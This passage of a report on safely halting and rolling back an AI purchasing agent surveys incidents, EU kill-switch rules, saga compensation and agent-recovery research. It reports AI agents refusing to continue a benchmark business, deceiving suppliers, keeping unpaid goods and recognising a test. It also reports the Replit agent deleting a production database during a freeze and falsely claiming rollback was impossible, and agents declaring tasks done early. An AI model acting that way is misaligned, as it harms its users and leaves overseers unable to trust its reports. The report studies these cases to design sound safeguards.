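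Meanwhile, the purchasing agent keeps buying for the old schedule. If a customer has cancelled a large machine, the agent may order 300,000 euros' worth of castings that nobody needs, which is event A. If a new job is missing from the schedule, the agent may fail to order an essential part, which is event B. Halting the planning agent can therefore cause both events even though the purchasing agent is working properly.

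An expiry date on each schedule would help. After that date, the purchasing agent could hold back large orders and alert a human planner. But the expiry should not stop the line by itself, because that would cause the same loss as event B.

The American broker Knight Capital lost money in a similar way. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight ran a disaster recovery test with artificial data one weekend in October 2011. That Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to produce automated price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

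### Going back to old software at Knight Capital

Knight's much larger failure, ten months later, shows how restoring an earlier state can go wrong. The software used no machine learning. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders for shares into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

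In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

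Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code in place. The old code was harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. Incoming orders still carried it, so Power Peg now ran on those servers too.

SMARS produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. When it stopped, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in 74 stocks it had sold without owning. Together, these positions had grown by an average of almost $150 million a minute. An earlier halt would have kept them smaller, but it would not have removed what had already built up.

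Knight could not safely leave those positions alone either. Holding them would expose it to market movements, and closing them quickly would push prices against it. Part of the loss was probably unavoidable by then, because SMARS had already raised the prices of shares it was buying and lowered those of shares it was selling. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about 7 percent of the combined size of the positions.

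The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no automatic control that stopped new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff during such an incident, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting is disruptive, because Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares and its customers relied on it. Without a rule agreed in advance, staff have to weigh that disruption against the unknown losses from waiting, which at Knight were growing by the minute. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

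A company with a learned agent faces the same problem when it goes back to an earlier model. That model may have worked well last year, but with different suppliers, tools and instructions. The company should test it under current conditions before relying on it as a fallback.

### The kill function in EU trading rules

EU rules on algorithmic trading require a control for emergencies like Knight's. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The Commission calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel only the orders of a faulty algorithm.

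*Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), lets the firm combine switches and procedures instead of relying on a single button, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them at once. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

The kill function required by the rule cancels only "unexecuted" orders, which are still waiting for a buyer or seller. At Knight, it could have stopped those orders from adding to the loss, but it would not have reversed the 4 million completed trades. In a separate article on business continuity, the Commission requires firms to have "alternative arrangements" for managing their outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. The article understandably does not specify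 these arrangements, because the right treatment depends on what the firm holds. Each firm must therefore work out how to handle the positions left by completed trades, which was the hardest part of Knight's problem.

Trading venues can do a little more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) gave them their own kill function, for example for when a member is technically unable to delete its orders. It also let them cancel completed transactions when their own trading systems malfunctioned. That provision did not cover faults in a member's algorithm, so a firm in Knight's position could not count on it.

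Cancelling everything may increase the risk. A trading firm that has just bought shares might have an order waiting to sell them. If it uses the kill function on all its orders, it also cancels that sale and is left holding the shares. Being able to cancel only some orders would help, but somebody then has to know, during an emergency, which orders reduce the firm's risk.

The trading rules don't apply to a factory, and EU law on AI has separate stop duties, but the factory could build something similar. The nearest equivalent would cancel every order placed in the last 24 hours, while cancellation is still free. On a normal day, that means 200 orders worth 800,000 euros. If the agent had placed an unneeded order for 300,000 euros that morning, the stop would cancel it at no cost. The stop would also cancel the order for the seal that the line can't run without, and the countdown to event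 B would start. A better design would mark orders for essential parts beforehand and keep them unless a buyer decided otherwise.

The kill function also has to keep working as the agent changes. ESMA's non-binding guidance for supervisors, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), lists a change to a kill switch's logic among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. ESMA also expects firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent. A factory that rents its purchasing agent from a software company would be wise to put the same condition in the contract.

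### Houses that Zillow still owned

Blocking new commitments worked no better at Zillow, an American property website that also bought and resold houses through Zillow Offers. The business relied on a model to forecast prices, and its forecasts had to be accurate three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so its stock grew by 6,648 homes.

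On 17 October 2021, news broke that Zillow was pausing new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company blamed a labour shortage but had also been paying too much. About two weeks later, Zillow was trying to sell some 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut its workforce by 25 percent.

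The pause applied to new offers and had no effect on the houses Zillow already owned or the purchases it had under contract. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its housing inventory by about $304 million because it had paid more for the homes than it now expected to receive. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it would buy in that quarter. Much of the loss was therefore still to come when the company stopped making offers.

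Zillow also had trouble selling the homes it owned. It attributed the low revenue of Zillow Offers mainly to a lack of capacity for renovating and reselling them. At the third quarter's rate of sales, 7,000 homes would have taken about seven months to sell, longer than the period over which Zillow needed to forecast prices. Until they sold, Zillow had to maintain and finance them, and their prices could fall further. It expected the wind-down to take several quarters.

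Zillow's pricing model is only partly comparable to a purchasing agent, because it did not send orders through software tools as an agent would, and people decided how fast the business should grow. But a factory can also buy faster than it can use or resell its purchases. Before relying on a block, the analyst should therefore add up the deliveries already on order and estimate how long the company would need to get rid of any surplus.

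### An agent that tried to close its business

In Zillow's case, managers decided when to stop. Agents can also decide this themselves, as happened in a simulation by Andon Labs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of the company's vending machine test, in which each agent started with $500, ordered goods by email and paid $2 a day for the machine.

One run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong after the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning its goods were due, before they had arrived. When this failed, it treated the delay as a breakdown of the whole business. It also acted as though ten days without sales would end the simulation, but the actual rule was ten consecutive days on which it couldn't pay the fee. After searching for a support team that didn't exist, it sent out a notice that the business was closing.

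The agent could not stop the daily fee, and the notice had no effect on the simulated business. When the next $2 left its account, the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. It then refused to continue and answered further prompts by insisting that the business was dead.

At that point, the agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the email about the delivery or checking the stock later. Waiting was a safe state with a very long holding time, but the agent left it for a state that existed only in its own messages.

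A long holding time is not enough, though. In another experiment with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, Backlund and Petersson raised the fee to $5, so the starting money covered only 100 days, and every run ended before day 100. They then removed the fee, which gave the agent unlimited time. Its sales did not improve, because it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. A factory that puts its purchasing into a waiting state should therefore also name the person who has to end it and set a date for ending it.

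These models are now old, and Andon Labs has deprecated the original benchmark. Its replacement, Vending-Bench 2, keeps the daily fee but adds suppliers who cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs reports that the best models now keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, so collapses like the one in 2025 are no longer typical of them.

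Results still vary widely between models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol ended with about $14,400 on average, second only to GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Opus 5.5 made about $9,200, less than its predecessor. All three newly tested models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, far more than even the leading models made.

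The scores have also become harder to interpret because some models recognise the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the original paper and came only twelfth. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and when a supplier went out of business, it correctly treated this as part of the test. If a purchasing agent made the same assumption about a real supplier, it might not look for a replacement until the factory had run out of parts.

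## Getting to that state: undoing, compensating and the time available

Halting a purchasing agent or blocking its orders prevents new commitments but leaves existing ones in place. Somebody has to undo or offset a bad order to bring the process into a safe state. Whether that is still possible depends on what the agent did and how soon anyone notices.

### Which actions the company can take back

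*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world. Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent deletes a file it has just created. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling for a fee, can offset it well enough. For an irreversible action, such as a settled payment, no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive.

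The factory's actions that change something can be sorted in the same way.

| Action | Class | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| drafting an order | reversible | delete the draft |
| sending an order, in the first 24 hours | compensable | cancel free of charge |
| sending an order, after 24 hours | compensable | cancel for 15 percent of its value |
| ordering goods that the supplier has since dispatched | irreversible | ask the supplier to take them back, or resell them |
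| paying the supplier | irreversible | ask for a refund |
| telling a supplier the highest price the factory would pay | irreversible | nothing |

A sent order moves down this table as time passes, even if nobody does anything. If the agent orders castings for 300,000 euros that nobody needs, cancelling costs nothing on the first day and 45,000 euros after that. Once the castings are on a lorry, the company owes the full price. A specification that lists orders only as "cancellable" leaves out these deadlines and costs.

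Some of the classifications are debatable. A free cancellation leaves the accounts as they were, but the supplier has read the order and may have turned another customer away. A supplier may agree to take goods back or refund a payment, but the table lists both as irreversible because the company can't force the supplier to agree, and a safety function shouldn't depend on the supplier's goodwill.

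The disclosed price is the easiest item to overlook, since no money moves. Suppose a supplier offers a part at 80 euros and the agent mentions that the factory would pay up to 90. If the factory buys 10,000 of these parts a year, the disclosure could cost it 100,000 euros a year, and the agent can't undo it with a later message.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model or planner can't avoid the cost of compensation once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong. This follows directly from their definitions, but it is still useful for deciding where to focus effort. A factory that negotiates 48 hours of free cancellation instead of 24 can correct more of its mistakes without paying a fee, whichever model it uses. It can also schedule irreversible steps last.

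### Sagas

The standard method for backing out of a series of steps comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with transactions that take hours or days. A database normally locks the records involved in a transaction until it is complete, and restores the old values if something fails. A long transaction therefore keeps other users of those records waiting.

Their solution was to split the long transaction into steps, T1 to Tn, each of which finishes on its own and releases its records. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating step, C1 for T1 and so on. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences takes place:

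T1, T2, …, Tn

or T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

In the second sequence, something goes wrong after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The final step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step succeeds.

A compensating step offsets the effect of the original step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem illustrate this with airline seats. Suppose a booking raises the number of reserved seats from 100 to 101, and other customers then reserve five more. To cancel the booking, the system has to subtract one from 106. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the other five reservations.

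The 300,000-euro order for castings could be a four-step saga. The carrier's fee and the deposit are invented, like the factory's other figures.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve 300,000 euros in the budget | release the money | any orders refused in the meantime for lack of budget |
| 2 | send the order to the supplier | cancel it | a fee of 45,000 euros after 24 hours; the supplier's knowledge of the order |
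| 3 | book a carrier to collect the castings | cancel the booking | a fee of 500 euros |
| 4 | pay a deposit of 60,000 euros | none needed | |

Suppose that two days after the order, the accounts department refuses to pay the deposit because it can't find a product that needs the castings. The system cancels the carrier, cancels the order and then releases the budget. The company is now in a safe state with respect to event A, the large unneeded order, but has lost 45,500 euros. The same sequence would have cost 500 euros on the first day.

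The budget may cause a worse problem. For two days, 300,000 euros were unavailable to other buyers, and the system may have refused an order for an essential seal. Releasing the money doesn't place that order again. In that case, the saga has dealt with event A but helped to cause event B, the stopped production line. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that other transactions can see a saga's partial results, because this lets those transactions proceed without waiting. The factory therefore has to look for orders that failed while the money was unavailable.

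The deposit comes last because if the company paid it before booking the carrier and the booking failed, it would have to ask the supplier for its 60,000 euros back. arc42's guide to software architecture lists placing an irreversible action too early as one of the ways sagas fail. A compensating step can also fail, in which case the system should retry it and call an operator if it keeps failing.

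Another failure on arc42's list is a step that seems to have timed out but succeeds late, so a charge arrives after its refund. The same can happen in purchasing if the agent's order gets stuck in an email queue. The agent gives up and sends a cancellation, and the supplier replies that there is nothing to cancel. An hour later, the order arrives and the supplier accepts it.

Businesses have long dealt with actions they can't literally undo. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work on connecting business software, gives the example of a letter already in the post. The company can't stop it, but it can phone the customer and ask them to ignore it. A reversed bank transfer leaves both the mistaken payment and the offsetting entry in the account, and both should stay there because an auditor needs to see what happened.

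### How far back to go

A saga that fails usually unwinds completely, though much of the work may still be good. Garcia-Molina and Salem allow save points, from which a saga can resume without starting again. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for agents whose user changes the instructions mid-task. The system finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, and plans again from there.

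They tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as organising an event or a trip. A separate model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Average quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
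| undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| know them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as a full restart but threw away 14.6 times fewer steps. In a factory, that would mean fewer cancellation fees and reordered parts. But in the experiment, the tools were simulated and already labelled by class. The factory would have to label its own tools and update the labels as contracts change.

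### Orders whose confirmation gets lost

Compensation also requires information about what happened, which agents often lack. For example, an agent might send an order for 150,000 euros' worth of parts and lose the connection before the supplier's confirmation arrives. If it sends the order again, the company may have bought 300,000 euros' worth.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault. Each task ran twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with the confirmation removed after the action had taken effect. The main study comprised 2,880 pairs of runs with two small Llama models across 12 business workflows, including payments, messages and database changes. The agents completed 83.5 percent of the tasks under normal conditions, but when the confirmation was lost on those same tasks, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of cases. Simply retrying caused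 a duplicate in 53 percent of the runs that used this method.

The usual remedy is to put a unique number on each request, so that the receiving system recognises a repeat and doesn't carry it out again. Where the receiving system supported these numbers, recovery succeeded every time without duplicates. But only three of the 12 workflows had this support, and duplicates still occurred in 45 percent of runs overall. A local log of the agent's requests helped very little, because it couldn't show whether the receiving system had acted on them.

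The Llama models are weak by current standards, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal performance and recovery in newer commercial models. Much of the problem lies outside the model. The factory can put a unique number on every order, but this prevents duplicates only if the supplier's system checks the number. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the supplier whether the order arrived before sending it again. A cancellation also depends on the supplier, who has to confirm it before it takes effect.

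### Recovery systems built for AI agents

Several research groups have adapted sagas to language-model agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that needs five bookings. Each booking is paired with a cancellation that follows the airline's, hotel's or railway's rules. If one booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones and replans the affected part of the trip. It stores the confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and links between bookings outside the language model, because the model may lose track of them in a long conversation.

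Their tests, from March 2025, show how easily this can happen. Claude 3.7 had to revise a family's Thanksgiving plans after a flight delay. Its new plan allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and left the oven unattended, although the instructions ruled out both. An agent that forgets a stated driving time could also forget a cancellation deadline. However, these were planning problems, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would reverse real bookings.

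STRATUS, an agent system for repairing cloud services, works more like a conventional undo function. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *POLAR* how it divides repairs into limited transactions and records every action in a stack. Depending on a measure of severity, the system either keeps a transaction or has an undo agent reverse it. This is easier in a company's own cloud than in purchasing, where part of every transaction is in another company's systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, found that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study from production.

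A later system, *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026), also checks the compensating actions themselves. Everything the language model produces is a proposal until a fixed program has checked it against a set of rules. The program refuses a cancellation that would leave other steps without something they depend on. For example, the factory shouldn't cancel an order for motor housings while motors that fit only those housings are on their way. Another rule prevents a repair from deleting the evidence of the fault that triggered it.

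Chang and Geng tested Mnemosyne on 80 proposals from four language models, and none that broke the rules took effect. Of the 40 that arrived mid-task, Mnemosyne accepted 24 and rejected 16. The guarantee covers only hazards that somebody has written a rule for, so if no rule links the housings to the motors, the cancellation goes through.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that operates ordinary applications through their screens. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. TaskVM marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and before a rollback it shows the user which effects it can't undo automatically. A separate verifier checks a fresh view of the screen to see whether a change has happened, instead of relying on the agent's report.

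Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks. One agent acted directly on what it saw, and the other wrote a plan first. All three used the GPT-5.6 Sol model.

| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every requirement | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Earlier state restored on request | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 19,960 seconds | 9,010 seconds | 6,695 seconds |

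TaskVM's lead of three or four tasks is too small to prove much. The difference in restoring an earlier state is more striking, but the two simpler agents had no restore function. The result therefore mainly shows that agents don't reliably improvise one. Even with a restore function, TaskVM failed in two of six cases. It also took more than twice as long as the direct agent, which matters when a cancellation deadline is approaching.

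Before an action, POLAR estimates whether the agent could undo it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensation scores less depending on what is lost, and an irreversible action or external side effect scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If the factory set the loss for a cancellation fee at 0.15 and was fully confident in its entry, the order would score 0.85 and pass. At 90 percent confidence, the order would score 0.765 and POLAR would block it.

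This score does not depend on the size of the order. A 15 percent fee costs 600 euros on an average order and 45,000 on the castings, yet both would score 0.85 unless the factory created separate entries for large orders.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. They compared it against alternatives that included having no safeguard and using a simplified form of SagaLLM's compensation. They made 150 attempts for each combination of model, business and safeguard. The table shows the average task reward, where higher is better, for a weaker and a stronger model.

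| Model and business | No safeguard | Simplified compensation | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.403 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retailer | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, retailer | 0.383 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

POLAR improved the results in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped most of the weaker models with airline bookings and often made the stronger models worse, possibly because weaker models make more mistakes worth blocking and stronger ones lose more good actions. The reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so it doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented. Losing good actions would be an extreme problem for a purchasing agent, because its job consists of commitments that are hard to take back. If the factory blocked them all, it would soon have event B.

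Recovery has been studied less than other aspects of agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, including records of their commitments to others. It finds much more work on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". A company that wants its agent's orders to be reversible will probably have to build much of the rollback mechanism itself.

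### An agent's wrong answer about recovery

It is unwise to rely on the agent to say whether a mistake can still be undone, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his production database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, then told him that a rollback would not work.

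In a post from the time that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible because all versions of the database were gone, but that "the rollback did work". The correct answer was in Replit's quick-start documentation, which, as The Stack points out, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

A language model can produce a confident answer about recovery without trying the rollback or looking for a backup. If Lemkin had accepted the answer, he might have started rebuilding data that he could have restored. In the factory, the agent might report that a supplier doesn't accept cancellations, although the contract allows free cancellation for 24 hours. A buyer who believed this and only checked the contract two days later would lose 45,000 euros on the castings.

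The opposite mistake is at least as dangerous. If the agent reports that it has cancelled an order but the supplier never received the cancellation, nobody has a reason to act until the goods arrive. In the TaskVM experiment, the direct agent often declared a task finished before the application had saved the change.

The Replit case is a single incident, so it can't show how often agents get this wrong. Better evidence about a cancellation is usually easy to get. The factory can check the contract to see whether cancellation is possible, and the supplier's confirmation to see whether it has happened. It can also test the procedure in advance by placing a small order with each major supplier and cancelling it.

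### Acting while a safe path still exists

Most safeguards for agents work by refusing dangerous actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing can itself be dangerous. If a car is heading for an obstacle, a system that declines to steer will cause the crash. They borrow a method from control engineering that both detects danger and searches for a way back to safety.

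The designer first defines failure and a margin that measures the distance from it. For a car, the margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is then the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does its best from now on:

V(state) = max over courses of action of (min over time of the margin)

If V is zero or more, at least one course of action avoids failure, and the state belongs to the safe set. If V is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure, even if everything still looks normal. A car ten metres from a wall is outside the safe set if it needs twenty metres to stop or turn.

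The same applies to the factory's stock. If the seals will run out before an ordinary delivery can arrive, the factory is already outside the safe set with respect to event B, even though the line is still running. A check that raises an alarm only when the shelf is empty would come too late.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate whether an action would take the system out of the safe set and, if so, to replace that action with a safer one. They first tested it in a simulation in which a model steers a vehicle past obstacles using only a written description of the scene.

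| System in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| comparison system with exact knowledge of the scene | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| model trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no special training for the task and are now old, so newer models might come closer. The shopping test is more relevant to purchasing but much smaller. An agent had to bring an overfilled cart below 50 dollars before checkout and could remove at most five items. For a cart worth 120 dollars, this was possible only if the five most expensive items cost more than 70 dollars together, and removing one cheap item could make it impossible. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, which suggests that a capable general model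 may not need special training for a problem this simple.

Another driving experiment has the clearest lesson for the factory, which is that a recovery method needs a warning early enough to act on. Pandya and colleagues combined a good recovery method with a monitor that looked only one step ahead. The combination did little better than the unprotected agent, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late to steer away.

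ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, flagging as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which its own recovery method could not save the vehicle. It was also trained with a simulator that showed the consequences of each action, and few companies have a reliable simulator of their suppliers. For a cancellation deadline, though, the factory can calculate the limit of the safe set with simple arithmetic.

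### The time budget for a cancellation

Free cancellation of an unneeded order is possible only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to cancel ≤ 24 hours

IEC 61508 defines a similar quantity for machines, the process safety time, as the time from a dangerous failure to the deadline for completing the protective action. The factory should use the longest time each stage can take, because some orders can miss the deadline even when the average order meets it.

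Suppose the company compares the day's orders with its actual needs every night, and a buyer takes six hours to review anything suspicious. An order placed just after one comparison waits almost 24 hours for the next. With the review, up to 30 hours pass before anybody contacts the supplier, and cancelling the castings by then costs 45,000 euros. A faster review wouldn't solve this, since the wait for the comparison alone can use up the whole day. The average wait is only 12 hours and the average decision comes after 18, so the arrangement looks adequate even though a bad order placed just after a comparison would be dealt with too late.

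With an hourly comparison, the decision comes after seven hours at most. This leaves 17 hours to send the cancellation and get the supplier's confirmation.

| Comparison | Longest wait | Review | Left for the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours | none; 6 hours too late |
| every 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| every hour | 1 hour | 6 hours | 17 hours |

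These figures are based on a buyer who can start at any time. If buyers work from 8:00 to 18:00 and a cancellation takes one hour, an order placed at 16:00 on a Monday comes up for review by 17:00. The buyer works on it for an hour that evening and five hours the next morning, and the supplier confirms the cancellation by 14:00, 22 hours after the order and just in time. The same order on a Friday misses the deadline by two days. Any order placed after 10:00 on a Friday might not be cancelled before the weekend. The company could pay a buyer to be on call, or it could hold large orders from Friday morning until Monday.

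Fast dispatch can shorten the time budget further. If a supplier ships goods from stock six hours after receiving an order, the company has six hours to cancel, whatever the contract allows for other orders. Even the hourly comparison, followed by a six-hour review, is then too slow. Castings made to order are unlikely to ship that quickly, but standard bearings from a batch of duplicate orders might.

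Event B has its own time limit. When the company has only two working days left to reorder a part, a check that runs once a day may use up one of them.

The specification must also state what happens if the buyer hasn't decided by the deadline. For most large orders, cancelling is the better default, since the company can usually order the same goods again the next day. But if the part is essential and the remaining stock will barely last until delivery, losing a day could stop the line and cost 80,000 euros. The company may then do better to let the order stand and risk the 15 percent fee.

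## Setting how reliable the protection must be

A check on the agent's orders can be fast enough and still fail. Its server may be down when a bad order arrives, or a buyer may confirm the order without reading it. The specification therefore has to state how often the company can accept such a failure. Functional safety has an established procedure for setting this number. Most of its arithmetic works for a purchasing agent, but some of the inputs are much harder to obtain than for a press.

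### Demand modes and bands

IEC 61508 measures reliability in two ways, depending on how often the safety function has to act. Each time it has to act is called a demand. For the check against event A (an unneeded order above 250,000 euros), a demand occurs whenever the agent tries to place such an order.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines low demand as less than one demand a year on average and high demand as one or more. In continuous mode, the safety function runs as part of normal operation. A relief valve usually works in low demand mode and the guard switch of a busy press in high demand mode. The fixed reorder rule that could stand in for the agent would run in continuous mode, because the factory depends on it every day.

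In low demand mode, the measure is the average probability that the function fails on demand. In high demand and continuous modes, it is the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the equipment unprotected.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
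|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

In its draft third edition, IEC keeps the bottom of the SIL 4 band as the lowest failure target for any single safety-related system. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, but railway signalling relies on it for many functions.

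ISO expresses the performance levels for machinery as dangerous failures per hour only.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

Other industries label their levels with letters, but the same letter can mean different things. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) places level A at the strict end in aviation and at the lenient end in the car industry. Anyone who asks a vendor for "level A" should also give the number it stands for.

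### How engineers arrive at a level

IEC doesn't prescribe a SIL for any safety function or a method for choosing one. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes two common methods.

To use a risk graph, an analyst estimates how bad the consequences of a hazardous event would be, how often and for how long somebody is exposed, how likely it is that they can't avoid the harm, and how probable the event is without the protection. The analyst then uses a chart to turn these estimates into a SIL. For event A, the company is exposed on every working day, and its chance of avoiding the loss depends mainly on the 24 hours of free cancellation. But engineers usually calibrate these charts for injuries, so the company would have to draw up its own for financial losses. ISO also warns that any method of estimating risk can give varying results, because the criteria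 are subjective.

A layer-of-protection analysis uses numbers instead. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies this by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

frequency of the hazardous event = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …

If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the gap determines how reliable an additional safety function has to be. The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event. If they are not, Jahanian recommends other methods, such as fault trees.

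### The calculation for event A

Suppose that twice a year the agent tries to place an unneeded order above 250,000 euros, and that the company tolerates one such order getting through every 100 years, or 0.01 a year.

required risk reduction = 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200

allowed probability of failure on demand = 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005

The check may miss one bad order in 200, which puts it in the SIL 2 band for low demand.

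Without any check, the agent itself would have to meet the target. It places 50,000 orders a year, so it could make this mistake only once in 5 million orders. The agent can attempt the mistake once in 25,000 orders and still meet the target if the check is in place.

A second layer would further relax the requirement on the first check. Suppose the company also compares orders with its needs every hour and cancels nine out of ten bad ones while cancellation is still free. Together, the two layers may let through at most 0.01 bad orders a year, so the first check may now fail with a probability of 0.05, or once in 20 attempts.

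This depends on the comparison being independent. The agent might order too much because the sales forecast is wrong, and the comparison might use the same forecast. If half of the bad orders happen this way, the comparison misses all of those and one in ten of the others, so it lets through 1.1 of the two orders a year instead of 0.2. The first check then has to achieve about 0.009, which is more than five times stricter. A separate source of information about what the factory needs may therefore be worth more than a better check.

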